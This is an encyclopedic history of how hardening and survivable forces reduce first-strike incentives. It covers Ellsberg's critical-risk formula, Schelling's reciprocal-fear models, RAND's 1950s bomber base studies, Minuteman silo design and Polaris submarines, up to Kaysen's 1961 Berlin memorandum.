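# Hardening and defensive technology as ways to reduce first-strike incentives, from nuclear forces to AI

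## Why unprotected weapons tempt both sides to strike first

Hardening means protecting a weapon, base, network or building so that it still works after an attack. Armies have always built fortifications, mostly to limit their own losses. In the late 1950s, a group of American strategists argued that protecting nuclear weapons also makes war less likely, because an enemy who cannot destroy them gains little by striking first. The idea later influenced the design of missile silos and submarines, as well as the arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), both as a military technology and as the object of a race between states.

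### Basic terms

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's forces before it can use them. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb such an attack and still inflict damage that the attacker would find unacceptable. Counterforce means attacking the enemy's weapons rather than its cities.

Michael Gerson, in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), traces the disagreement over nuclear targets to two American books published in 1946. Bernard Brodie saw the atomic bomb as a threat to cities and thought no victory was worth having if the loser could retaliate. William Borden expected a "war-between-the-bases" and thought the side that destroyed the other's nuclear forces by surprise would win. Which of them was right depends largely on whether nuclear forces can survive an attack.

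Weapons can be protected by passive defence, which uses concrete, dispersal or concealment to help them withstand or avoid a hit, or by active defence, which shoots the attacker down. Passive defence can be very simple. TWZ's *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center* describes Pentagon guidance that recommends netting and cables against drones. For years before that, US officers often doubted that hardening bases was worth the money.

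A defence that is inadequate for a city can still be good enough for a missile force. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that an air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a very large bomb is discouraging, but one that saves a good part of the retaliatory force may be enough for deterrence. He concluded that a weapon that can kill people but cannot damage the other side's forces is defensive, in the sense that its owner has no reason to use it first.

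"Defence-forward" technology here means technology that helps a defender more than an attacker, such as a thicker silo door. The term is unrelated to "defend forward", the US cyber doctrine under which American operators work inside other countries' networks to stop attacks near their source. Intruding into a foreign network is not defence-forward, whatever the purpose, and the network's owner may well mistake it for the start of an attack.

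Two kinds of stability recur throughout the debate. First-strike stability means that neither side, even in a crisis, gains enough by striking first to make it tempting. Pollack, an analyst at the Middlebury Institute, gives "crisis stability" as another name for it. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels driven to build more weapons by what the other builds. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) includes both in its baseline definition of "strategic stability", but Francis Gavin's essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that this wider term has never had an agreed meaning.

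Larger arsenals on both sides can make a first strike harder. Schelling imagined a state that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and an enemy whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one on the ground. Against 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. Schelling called this example too simple to be a strong argument for an arms race, and it assumes that each missile carries one warhead. But Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) reached a related conclusion in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, which compares how a state would fare if it struck first with how it would fare if it waited. They found that cutting numbers alone does little for stability and may even reduce it, because the type of weapon and how it is based matter more.

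### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A government pre-empts when it strikes because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War, although Kurtulus (2007) criticizes that label in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*. A preventive attack comes much earlier. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from later acquiring nuclear weapons, at a time when no Iraqi attack was imminent.

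A government considering a pre-emptive attack wants to strike first rather than second, and needs to know what the enemy will do in the next hours or days. Preventive attack is meant to bring on the fight sooner rather than later, and the case for it depends on a forecast of how strong the enemy will be years from now. International law has traditionally tolerated pre-emptive attack in narrow circumstances and mostly condemned preventive attack.

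Hardening works much better against pre-emption than against preventive attack. If both sides' weapons can survive an attack, a government that fears one tonight can wait. But a government that fears its rival's growth may decide to attack before the rival finishes hardening its weapons. Once a protected force exists, it also makes preventive attack dangerous for the attacker. If that force will take three years to build, however, the state lacks its protection until then, and others can judge from the programme how long they have to attack.

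### A worked example

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the US Air Force's main think tank, the RAND Corporation, expressed the choice of whether to strike first as a short formula in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He was partly restating in symbols what his colleague Albert Wohlstetter had argued from studies of exposed bomber bases.

Suppose that peace costs a government 0, that striking first costs it F, and that being struck first costs it S. The government believes that the other side will strike with probability p. If it strikes, it pays F for certain. If it waits, it pays S with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × S. Striking is the cheaper course when p × S is greater than F, that is, when

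p > F/S.

Suppose a government would lose 20 by striking first (F) and 100 by being struck first (S), so the threshold is 0.2. If it puts the chance of attack at 25 per cent, it expects to lose 25 by waiting and 20 by striking, so it strikes, although it would much prefer peace. The warning signs of an ordinary crisis might be enough to raise its estimate above the threshold.

If the other side moves its missiles into hardened silos, a first strike no longer disarms it, and the attacker must expect retaliation. F rises to 90 while S stays at 100, so the threshold, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk", becomes 0.9. The government will wait unless it is almost sure that an attack is coming. If F reaches S, the government has no reason to strike under this formula, even when the enemy's attack is certain.

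When one country protects its weapons, it raises the other country's threshold for striking first. The protected country benefits because its enemy has less reason to rush. This is why it can make sense for a strategist to want the enemy's weapons to be safe as well.

More weapons do not have the same effect. Ellsberg took the case of American missiles in Europe that were fixed, slow to launch and unprotected. They would add little to the cost of a well-planned Soviet first strike, which could destroy them on the ground, but they would make an American first strike a good deal worse for the Soviet Union. He gave no figures. With invented ones, the three situations look like this from the side that is deciding whether to attack:

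| The other side's forces | F | S | Threshold F/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Hardened, able to retaliate | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Exposed, with further exposed missiles close by | 22 | 150 | 0.15 |

Ellsberg therefore advised states to protect their retaliatory forces only by means that do not much improve their own ability to strike first. His examples were Polaris submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles. If a protected weapon is good at destroying silos, it also raises the enemy's S, and some of the benefit of protecting it is lost.

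### When fear feeds on fear

The example takes p as given. In a crisis, each government's estimate of p depends on what it thinks the other fears, which in turn depends on what the other thinks of it. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither man wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to only because he thinks the same.

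Schelling asked whether this circle can drive two calculating players into a war that neither wants. In his first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a fixed probability, known to both sides, of attacking irrationally or by mistake.

If that probability is 0.2 on each side, a player that plans to hold back has an expected payoff of 0.64, compared with 0.4 for attacking. Each player can work this out and knows the other has too, so both hold back, and the danger of war stays at the level set by possible mistakes. If the probability is 0.8 on either side, the player who faces it does better to attack. The other player knows this and attacks too.

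If a successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, peace holds as long as each side's probability of a mistaken attack stays below 1 − h. Here h is 0.5, so the limit is also 0.5. Hardening raises the limit by lowering h. When h is 0.1, the limit is 0.9.

So for these players, fear adds nothing to the original danger below the limit, and war is certain above it. Schelling had expected a gradual escalation but did not find one. The result depends heavily on the assumption that both sides know both probabilities, which no government in a real crisis does.

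He then found that fears do compound if people shoot from nervousness, because each man's visible nerves make the other more nervous. Fears can also compound in a council that decides by vote, if its members have different thresholds and chance affects who turns up. Finally, they can compound between perfectly rational governments that depend on imperfect warning systems, which is the case that matters most for nuclear forces.

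A warning system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. On a fixed budget, an operator can reduce one error only by increasing the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will sensibly accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real attacks, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. The other government is then in more danger and has reason to adjust its own system in the same way, so the risk of war grows without anyone deciding to start one. While Schelling was writing, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described such a scenario to the press in Moscow, in which two bomber fleets, both launched on false alarms or as a precaution, meet over the Arctic and each takes the other for an attack.

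The spiral stops if the two sides react weakly enough to each other. Suppose that for every extra percentage point of danger from its rival, each government lets its own chance of a mistaken attack rise by half a point. An initial rise of one point on one side then leads to a further rise of a quarter of a point on that same side, then a sixteenth, and the total settles at about 1.33 points. If each reacts with 1.2 points instead, every rise is larger than the last and the spiral continues. Schelling's condition for the spiral to stop is that the product of the two reactions is less than 1. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, compares the first case to a dish that rocks back to rest after a nudge and the second to a pencil balanced on end.

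Wilson also traces Schelling's mathematics to the Keynesian models of national income he had trained on, in which economists asked the same question about spending. On Wilson's account, Wohlstetter and others then applied the word "stability" to basing plans they had worked out years before. The model may still be sound, but its popularity is weak evidence that it is.

The two governments in the warning model would both be safer with less sensitive systems. If their other risks were equal, they would even gain from having none. An agreement to do this is hard to enforce because sensitivity depends mainly on how each government interprets ambiguous evidence, which inspectors cannot observe. Schelling therefore turned to measures that the other side can observe. Each government could visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or both could pay for better warning, with the richer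 side helping the poorer. In the 1960 book he added that a government whose retaliatory forces can survive an attack has less need to react quickly to what may be a false alarm. Hardening those forces therefore gives the government time to check the warning, and also makes a first strike more dangerous for the attacker.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The threshold formula applies to a government that knows how it values each outcome, acts as a single decision-maker and controls its forces. Ellsberg acknowledged that real behaviour might be impulsive or badly coordinated, and that subordinates might act without orders. He made a further argument that is plausible but does not follow from the formula. He thought a wide gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking would help even then, because leaders with little to gain from war take more care to avoid accidents.

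Accidents can begin far from any leader. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a recent collection of essays, describes one from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. A bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an intruder alert, and an airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm for the start of war. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The same essay calls the assumption of rational leaders untenable, since people under time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. If so, raising F from 20 to 90 may do less than the formula implies. Protected weapons should still help by giving leaders more time, which they may need more when they are frightened.

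The example accounts for political aims only by assuming that peace brings no losses. A government that is losing a limited war, or its allies, may expect large losses from peace. If peace brings a loss of K, the threshold becomes (F − K)/(S − K). With K at 15, it falls from 0.2 to about 0.06 when the other side's weapons are exposed, and only from 0.9 to about 0.88 when they are hardened. Hardening still works well in this case, but the calculation does not explain why K is high. Gavin objects more broadly that Schelling and his colleagues put weapons technology at the centre of why wars start and read the history of the world wars too simply. He also points out that Schelling, in a memo that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of 1961, advised using nuclear weapons, if at all, to raise the level of risk and so put pressure on Moscow. A government that follows such advice is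 trying to make its opponent more afraid, and in the warning model fear drives the spiral.

Some leaders will not strike first, whatever odds the formula gives. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime atomic bomb project, said in 1957 that American reluctance to strike first was a military disadvantage but also helped to prevent a world war, provided that the Soviet leaders knew of it. In October 1973 Israel's government expected an attack but decided against pre-empting it because of the political damage abroad. A defender of the formula can include that damage in F, but this risks making the rule fit any decision after the event. If many leaders are this reluctant, exposed weapons are less dangerous than a threshold of 0.2 suggests, and hardening prevents fewer wars than its advocates hoped. Later laboratory experiments gave people a version of this choice.

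## Bombers on open airfields, 1951–1960

The base studies that Ellsberg later restated as a formula began in the summer of 1951, when the US Air Force asked RAND a set of questions about its bombers. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the nuclear bombers, expected to have about 1,600 B-47s by 1956. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles (3,240 km) away and return without refuelling. SAC's home bases were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets, so SAC planned to keep most of the bombers in the United States in peacetime and fly them to overseas bases once war broke out.

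### The 1954 base study

Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, judged a base by four distances: to the targets, to good entry points into Soviet air defences, to the source of fuel and other supplies, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. They then compared four ways of fighting the same war. Bombers could operate from forward bases overseas, from overseas bases further back, from the United States with refuelling by tanker aircraft, or from the United States with refuelling stops of only a few hours at overseas airfields.

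Extending range with tankers was very expensive. A B-47 force cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles as at 1,750, and ten times as much at 5,200. Adding an overseas refuelling base raised the three-year cost of a bomber wing by only about 15 per cent. Destroying 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets cost 3.2 times as much with a force that relied on tankers as with one that refuelled on the ground.

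Overseas airfields also gave bombers better routes into the Soviet Union. Bombers flying directly from the United States would arrive from the north, where Soviet fighters could concentrate. From airfields around the Soviet border they could approach from several sides, and from the south they could make better use of darkness. But because of supply, operating overseas raised a wing's peacetime cost by more than half, with little difference between near and far bases.

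A base close to the Soviet Union is also easy for Soviet bombers to reach. About five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, and crews there would have too little warning to fly their aircraft away. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a single mass attack, with 120 atomic bombs aimed at SAC, could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers in the United States if warning was inadequate. With adequate warning, they estimated the loss at below 20 per cent, because most of the aircraft would have left.

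They recommended keeping the bombers at home and refuelling them on the ground overseas. Their best argument was that this system depended least on guesses about Soviet strength. Well-defended forward bases performed tolerably against 30 Soviet bombs, but against 120 they cost as much as the tanker force for the same result. The Soviets could offset more bases or wider spacing between aircraft with more or bigger bombs, but bombing an overseas base while the bombers were away would not destroy them.

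The comparison measured destruction delivered for a given cost. It did not count the effect of each system on Soviet fears.

### Missiles against parked aircraft

The next report, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), turned to the home bases and to the ballistic missiles that the Soviet Union would soon have. It began with Soviet bombers, which were already dangerous enough. One hypothetical attack, plotted on maps for 1956, sent 56 bombers towards 29 SAC bases, mostly singly and at night, through gaps in radar cover. Only one would have shown up as an unidentified aircraft early enough to give useful warning. By RAND's calculation, the attack would have damaged or destroyed 86 per cent of SAC's bombers.

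Intercontinental missiles would cut warning to minutes. The missile that RAND expected by 1960 or 1961 was very inaccurate: half of those fired would land more than 5 nautical miles from the target. (Engineers call this distance the circular error probable, or CEP.) A parked bomber is so fragile, however, that a one-megaton explosion could disable it from about 4.3 nautical miles away. If R is the distance at which the explosion destroys the target, the standard formula for the chance that one missile succeeds is

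p = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

With these numbers, p is about 0.4. A force of 250 such missiles would disable most of SAC, even if fewer than half worked.

A shelter that cuts R to a tenth lowers p from 0.4 to about 0.005. RAND calculated that the Soviet Union would need 16,800 missiles, rather than 250, to destroy 80 per cent of the bombers if they were in shelters able to withstand a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch. One design, which cost about $1.6 million per aircraft, lowered a B-52 into a concrete pit under a sliding steel roof and could bring it back to ground level in two minutes.

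Manned bombers could drop megaton bombs accurately enough to destroy aircraft inside the shelters, so the aircraft still had to leave before the bombers arrived. Radioactive fallout from a missile attack might keep them on the ground. After a 500-missile attack, crews at half of the bases would have had to wait roughly two hours or more for the radiation to decline, and at over a third of the bases Soviet bombers would have arrived before the wait was over. RAND proposed washing selected areas of pavement with a moving film of water, and extending the radar line southwards so that bombers could not fly around it.

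The full programme of some fifty measures would cost $3.4 billion over six years, about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defences. RAND compared it with other ways to spend the same money, assuming a war that opened with an attack by 250 Soviet missiles and 300 heavy bombers. With the full programme, SAC could destroy 85 per cent of a set of Soviet cities in retaliation, compared with about 8 per cent if it bought 90 more B-52s and their tankers but kept none of its force on alert.

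### Six hurdles

By 1958 many politicians and writers believed that nuclear weapons on both sides had made general war almost impossible. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that they had confused owning weapons with being able to use them after an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with missiles to carry them, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were at ten different places, in shelters that could survive unless they were inside the crater, the chance of one surviving was about one in a million.

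A force meant for retaliation, he wrote, has to clear six hurdles:

1. It must operate in peacetime for years, at a bearable cost and without accidents or dangerous false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel.
5. It must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
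6. It must destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

Losses compound at each hurdle. If, for example, four-fifths of a force cleared each of the last five hurdles, only about a third of it would complete its mission. A measure that helps at one hurdle can hurt at another. Submarines are hard to find, but orders may not reach them. Small missiles are easy to move or hide, but they carry few decoys. An enemy can study the weakest point in advance and choose when to attack.

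The argument that deterrence needs effort is convincing. How much effort depends on how much damage would deter the Soviet leaders, and Wohlstetter's argument on that point was weaker. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well, so leaders who feared something worse might find a feeble retaliation bearable. But a government that has survived such losses in a war forced on it will not necessarily choose a war that might repeat them. Someone could accept all six hurdles and still believe that a few surviving bombs were enough to deter.

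### What each remedy protects, and what it risks

Protecting bombers had no single best method, and some methods that made a surprise attack harder also made an accident more likely.

| Remedy | What it protects | Where it fails | Risk it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters | Aircraft and crews, against inaccurate missiles | Accurate bombers with large bombs; fallout that keeps aircraft inside | Low, since crews can wait |
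| Dispersal | Part of the force, against a small attack | An extra bomb costs less than an extra base | Looser control over scattered weapons |
| Fewer bombers overseas | Aircraft that would have little warning near Soviet territory | Most bombers still need to refuel abroad | Allies may doubt American protection |
| Ground alert | Bombers ready to leave within minutes | Missiles that arrive before take-off | Hasty action on a false alarm |
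| Airborne alert | Bombers already in the air | Only a few can fly at once | Crashes of armed aircraft |
| Early warning | Any aircraft able to leave or take cover in time | Jamming, and routes around the radar | False alarms |

Dispersal appealed to many people because it was simple. Wohlstetter compared the cost of a heavy bomber squadron, about half a billion dollars over five years including tankers and other equipment, with that of a Soviet missile, perhaps $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. Some dispersal was still worth paying for, because it forced the attacker to send a larger raid, which radar operators were more likely to recognise.

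SAC withdrew many of its bombers from overseas in the 1950s and used the foreign bases mainly for refuelling. The United States then arranged to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, in fixed positions apparently without blast protection. Wohlstetter warned that they might provoke an attack, and Ellsberg later used exposed missiles in Europe to illustrate why.

Airborne alert gave the best protection to the aircraft that were flying. But according to RAND, spending the whole $3.4 billion on it would have raised the average share of SAC's aircraft in the air only from 4 to 9 per cent, and their tanks would have been less than half full on average. SAC later kept a small number of armed B-52s aloft around the clock. It stopped after two of them crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

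The Air Force never built the bomber shelters, the largest item in RAND's programme. By 1960 SAC had about a third of its bombers on ground alert, ready to take off within 15 minutes. Putting bombers on alert was quicker than building shelters, and it also prepared the force for attack. The remaining bombers stayed in the open. Heavy bombers are still parked in the open today, and Ukrainian drones destroyed several Russian ones there in 2025.

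### Launching on a false alarm

A bomber on ground alert survives only if it takes off before the attack arrives, so its commander has to act on early, uncertain signs of one. RAND accepted that SAC could not be sure of responding to a real attack unless it also responded to some false alarms. The 1954 study had suggested an automatic trigger for evacuating the bases, based on a running count of unidentified aircraft. It would be set so that it might go off two or three times a year.

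This is tolerable if crews can turn back. SAC's "fail-safe" procedure, which became public in 1958, told crews to fly to a set point and return unless they received an order to continue. Under the alternative, they would fly on to their targets unless recalled. Suppose 300 bombers take off on a false alarm and each has one chance in a thousand of missing a radio message. If they need a message to turn back, the chance that at least one flies on to bomb the Soviet Union is about 26 per cent. After five such alarms it is about 78 per cent. If they need a message to continue, a missed message in a false alarm does no harm, and in a real war missed messages would keep less than one bomber, on average, out of the attack.

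Missiles had no such procedure, because nobody could reliably call one back. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, explained the difficulty to Congress in 1959 (quoted in Wohlstetter 1960, *On the Value of Overseas Bases*). He imagined being told at 2.30 in the morning that radar had picked up 1,000 objects, that a computer had identified them as missiles, and that he had about 12 minutes left. He would send off the alert bombers at once but hold his missiles, because two or three minutes later the operator might tell him that the blips had disappeared. The missiles would have to "ride out the attack", so their sites had to be hardened.

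Events bore him out on 5 October 1960, when a new warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported a large missile attack. RAND had warned in 1956 that the sun and meteors might confuse such radars. Officers had several reasons to doubt the report, including that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In a severe crisis, they might not have had those reasons, and if the only way to save American missiles had been launching them immediately, the officers would have had only minutes to find others.

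Shelters reduce this pressure, but warning is still useful. RAND wanted at least three to five minutes' notice of a missile attack, enough time for people on the base to run for cover. A false alarm would only interrupt their sleep. The advantage of shelters over quick launch is greatest for weapons that cannot be recalled.

### Safe weapons on both sides

Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, proposed a new kind of arms control based on each side's interest in the safety of the other's weapons. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both gain from reducing the advantage of striking first, unless the Soviet Union had already decided to attack. Neither would have to trust the other, and the agreement might lead to more weapons or higher spending if the additional forces were better protected.

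Schelling suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might allow each other to build radar posts on their territory, or ban tests of large weapons so that neither could learn how well its missiles would work against hardened sites. He also saw that such measures would be hard to negotiate, because a satellite that gives warning one year may help an attacker find targets the next, and a measure narrow enough to analyse properly may favour one side too much for the other to sign. He was more hopeful about informal restraint, and pointed to the pause in nuclear testing that both sides were probably observing without a treaty.

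From 10 November to 18 December 1958, experts from five Western and five Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Western delegations wanted a technical study of how inspectors could watch bombers, missiles and other forces. The Soviet side wanted to combine inspection with political steps in Europe, including cuts in foreign troops and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The conference ended without agreement.

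Inspection alone would have done little against the attacks that worried RAND. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Wohlstetter objected that a photograph can show a missile base but not what its crew intends to do. He added that inspection is easier when both sides have protected forces, because a few hidden weapons then make little difference, whereas they could decide a war if both sides had only a handful of exposed weapons. On this view, hardening makes arms control easier. The failure at Geneva did not stop either government from protecting its own forces.

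### Soviet strength and American plans in hindsight

Critics have said that RAND's analysts frightened themselves with a Soviet force that did not exist, and for the early 1960s this is largely right. RAND tested its programme against a Soviet force of 500 intercontinental missiles and 500 heavy bombers, and against a "low" case of 250 missiles and 300 bombers. In September 1961, after the first satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers, and even that was probably too high. It had fewer than 200 heavy bombers. RAND had relied on official estimates and often used numbers lower than those, but it had also warned that past estimates tended to be too small. RAND was right that the programme made sense at every level of Soviet strength it had studied, but the actual level was lower than all of them.

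The weakness of the bases was more real. One of RAND's hypothetical attacks for 1956 used 56 aircraft, and another used 148, most of them old medium bombers on one-way flights. The Soviet Union had hundreds of those. To succeed, however, their crews would have had to navigate at night to dozens of airfields and arrive almost together. No Soviet plan for such an attack has come to light since the archives partly opened. RAND's calculations are good evidence that parked bombers were easy to destroy, but not that an attack was imminent, and RAND itself did not think one was.

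Some commanders thought protection mattered less because they did not intend to let their bombers be caught on the ground. Robert Sprague, an industrialist who reviewed SAC's readiness for Eisenhower in 1957, later recalled a conversation with General Curtis LeMay, who had commanded SAC for nearly nine years. LeMay said that if he saw Soviet bombers gathering for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay replied that it was his policy.

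RAND had rejected pre-emption the year before because an American government would need time and wide consultation to decide on war, and the secret might get out. Even a government that planned to strike first would need protected bombers while it prepared. Eisenhower's government formally ruled out preventive war in 1954, but the war plan that took effect in 1961 included an option to attack before Soviet weapons had left the ground.

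LeMay was probably right that such an attack would have destroyed much of the Soviet long-range force, which was smaller and less ready than SAC. Soviet officers understood the danger, and in February 1955 Marshal Pavel Rotmistrov wrote in the General Staff's journal that Soviet forces must be ready to forestall a surprise attack by striking first. The Soviets had few other ways to save their weapons. Their first intercontinental missiles, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, stood on open launch pads and took hours to prepare for firing.

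## Silos and submarines, 1960–1967

The first American intercontinental missiles were almost as exposed as the Soviet ones. The earliest Atlas missiles stood above ground, and their crews had to load liquid oxygen before firing. In 1958 the US Air Force began work on Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile. It could stay ready to fire for long periods in an unmanned underground silo, so it did not have to escape an attack as a bomber did. The US Navy put its own solid-fuel missile, Polaris, in submarines, which an attacker would first have to find.

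### How a silo protects a missile

A nuclear explosion near the ground sends out a wave of compressed air. Engineers measure the wave's strength by its overpressure, the pressure above normal air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). About 5 psi wrecks most houses. A silo is a vertical tube of reinforced concrete with a heavy door level with the ground, so the wave passes over it instead of striking a wall.

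The explosion also shakes the ground. A missile bolted to the silo would take the full shock, so engineers hang it on springs and leave a gap around it, called rattle space, for it to swing without hitting the wall. In *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a 1975 RAND report, Builder, Kephart and Laupa judged that the weak points of the improved Minuteman silos were the rattle space and the missile's alignment for launch, rather than the concrete. A silo may therefore survive an attack that leaves its missile unable to launch.

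Most Minuteman silos stood 3 to 5 nautical miles (5.6 to 9.3 km) apart, too far for one warhead to destroy two. An attacker therefore had to target each missile separately, whereas one bomb might destroy fifty bombers on an airfield. Each squadron of 50 missiles had five control centres, each with a crew of two, any of which could launch any missile in the squadron.

The first Minuteman became operational in December 1962, in silos that could withstand 100 psi. The 1963 model had 300-psi silos, as did Minuteman II when it entered service in 1965. The Air Force later began strengthening the Minuteman II silos to at least 1,000 psi. Unlike its silos, the first model's support buildings had no blast protection, and its batteries lasted six hours after outside power failed. Minuteman II had hardened support buildings and a generator that could run for nine weeks. A president who wanted a day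 to think after an attack could have relied on Minuteman II but not on the first model.

### What the concrete was worth

The formula that RAND applied to parked bombers also works for silos. The distance within which an explosion destroys the target, now usually called the lethal radius (LR), is much shorter because a silo is so much stronger than a bomber. The chance that one warhead destroys one silo is

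p = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²).

The formula follows from assuming that a missile's errors in range and direction are independent and follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The chance that a warhead lands within a distance r of its target is then 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). CEP is the distance at which this chance is one half, so writing σ in terms of CEP and setting r equal to LR gives the formula. It leaves out any steady error that pushes every warhead to the same side, and it treats the silo as certain to fail if the warhead lands within LR and certain to survive otherwise.

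If an attacker's warheads have a CEP of 1,000 metres and LR is 600 metres, each warhead has about a 22 per cent chance of destroying its target silo. If stronger construction cuts LR to 300 metres, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of destroying one silo, the attacker needs 10 warheads in the first case and 37 in the second, even if none malfunctions.

Close to an explosion, pressure falls roughly with the cube of distance, so a silo must be about eight times as strong to halve LR. Strengthening a silo from 100 to 300 psi shortens LR by about 30 per cent, which in this example would lower the chance from 22 to about 11 per cent. The attacker can undo a halving of LR with a bomb eight times as powerful or a missile twice as accurate. Accuracy therefore matters far more than explosive power, and later gains in accuracy removed much of the protection that the concrete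 had provided.

The first Minuteman had a CEP of 5,000 feet, about 1.5 km. Against single-warhead missiles of that accuracy, silos reversed the economics that Wohlstetter had described for bomber bases, where an extra bomb cost much less than an extra airfield. An attacker now had to use many missiles to destroy one in a silo. By 1975, Builder and colleagues reported, analysts generally accepted that three warheads could not reach the same silo in a single wave without a serious risk that the blast or debris from one would disable another.

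### Hiding at sea

A submarine's hull is weaker than a silo, but the submarine is protected because an attacker doesn't know where it is. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles that had a range of about 1,200 nautical miles (2,200 km). Its nuclear reactor needed no air, so it could stay under water for weeks.

An attacker who knows only the general area of a missile submarine has to bomb all of it. Suppose that the submarine may be anywhere in a million square kilometres of sea, and that one large bomb sinks any submarine within 5 km. Each bomb then covers about 79 square kilometres, so destroying the submarine's 16 missiles takes about 12,700 bombs. Doubling the missiles' range can let the submarine reach its targets from up to four times as much sea. The Polaris model of 1964 had about twice the range of the first.

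Following each submarine out of port or locating it by sound is much cheaper, but the Soviet navy of the early 1960s had little ability to do either. Whether new sensors will make submarines easier to track is now in dispute. Submarines in port were not protected by concealment, and radio signals reach submerged ones only with difficulty. Polaris was too inaccurate to threaten hardened silos. This made it a defensive weapon by Schelling's definition, since it gave the Soviet Union little reason to fear for its missiles.

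Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, expanded both the Minuteman and Polaris programmes. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a State Department guide to documents from the period, records that Eisenhower's government had planned for 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964 and 19 Polaris submarines. In February 1961 McNamara brought five submarines forward by ten months. He chose to build more Polaris missiles rather than more Minuteman missiles because Polaris was invulnerable, but he also proposed doubling Minuteman production capacity. By that autumn he was recommending 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles by mid-1967, and the United States reached those numbers.

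### Forecast and temptation, 1960–1961

Some Pentagon analysts expected forces of this kind to make a successful first strike impossible for either side. On 26 January 1961, the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group briefed McNamara on WSEG-50, a study finished a month earlier. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the briefing quotes the study's main conclusion, that both countries should be able to keep a retaliatory force that the other could not neutralise "without a major technological breakthrough". The study also found that attacking Soviet weapons would not reliably keep American losses acceptable, even if the United States struck first. The analysts already called this a "nuclear stalemate" and recommended stronger local forces so that fewer disputes would raise the question of nuclear war.

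WSEG-50 was a forecast for the mid-1960s. In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev was threatening Western access to West Berlin, no Minuteman was in service, and American intelligence was finding that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a White House memorandum by the economist Carl Kaysen dated 5 September, addressed what the United States should do if it lost a ground battle over the city.

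The existing war plan could launch about 3,400 nuclear weapons at the Soviet Union, its allies and China. Planners expected the full attack to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. Kaysen doubted that a president would order this attack after the defeat of a few divisions. He also thought the Soviet Union would see such a large attack coming and retaliate. He outlined a much smaller one.

Kaysen counted 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 forward bases for bombers on the way to the United States, and 16 points at no more than eight missile sites. Strikes on the forward bases could wait an hour. Of the other 62 points, 21 were close enough to another for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. The United States would send 55 to allow for losing a quarter on the way. They would fly in low at widely separated places, and the first and last bombs would fall within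 15 minutes of each other. Kaysen estimated that the attack would kill between 500,000 and one million Soviet people. The United States would hold back most of its forces and threaten to attack Soviet cities if Soviet leaders retaliated.

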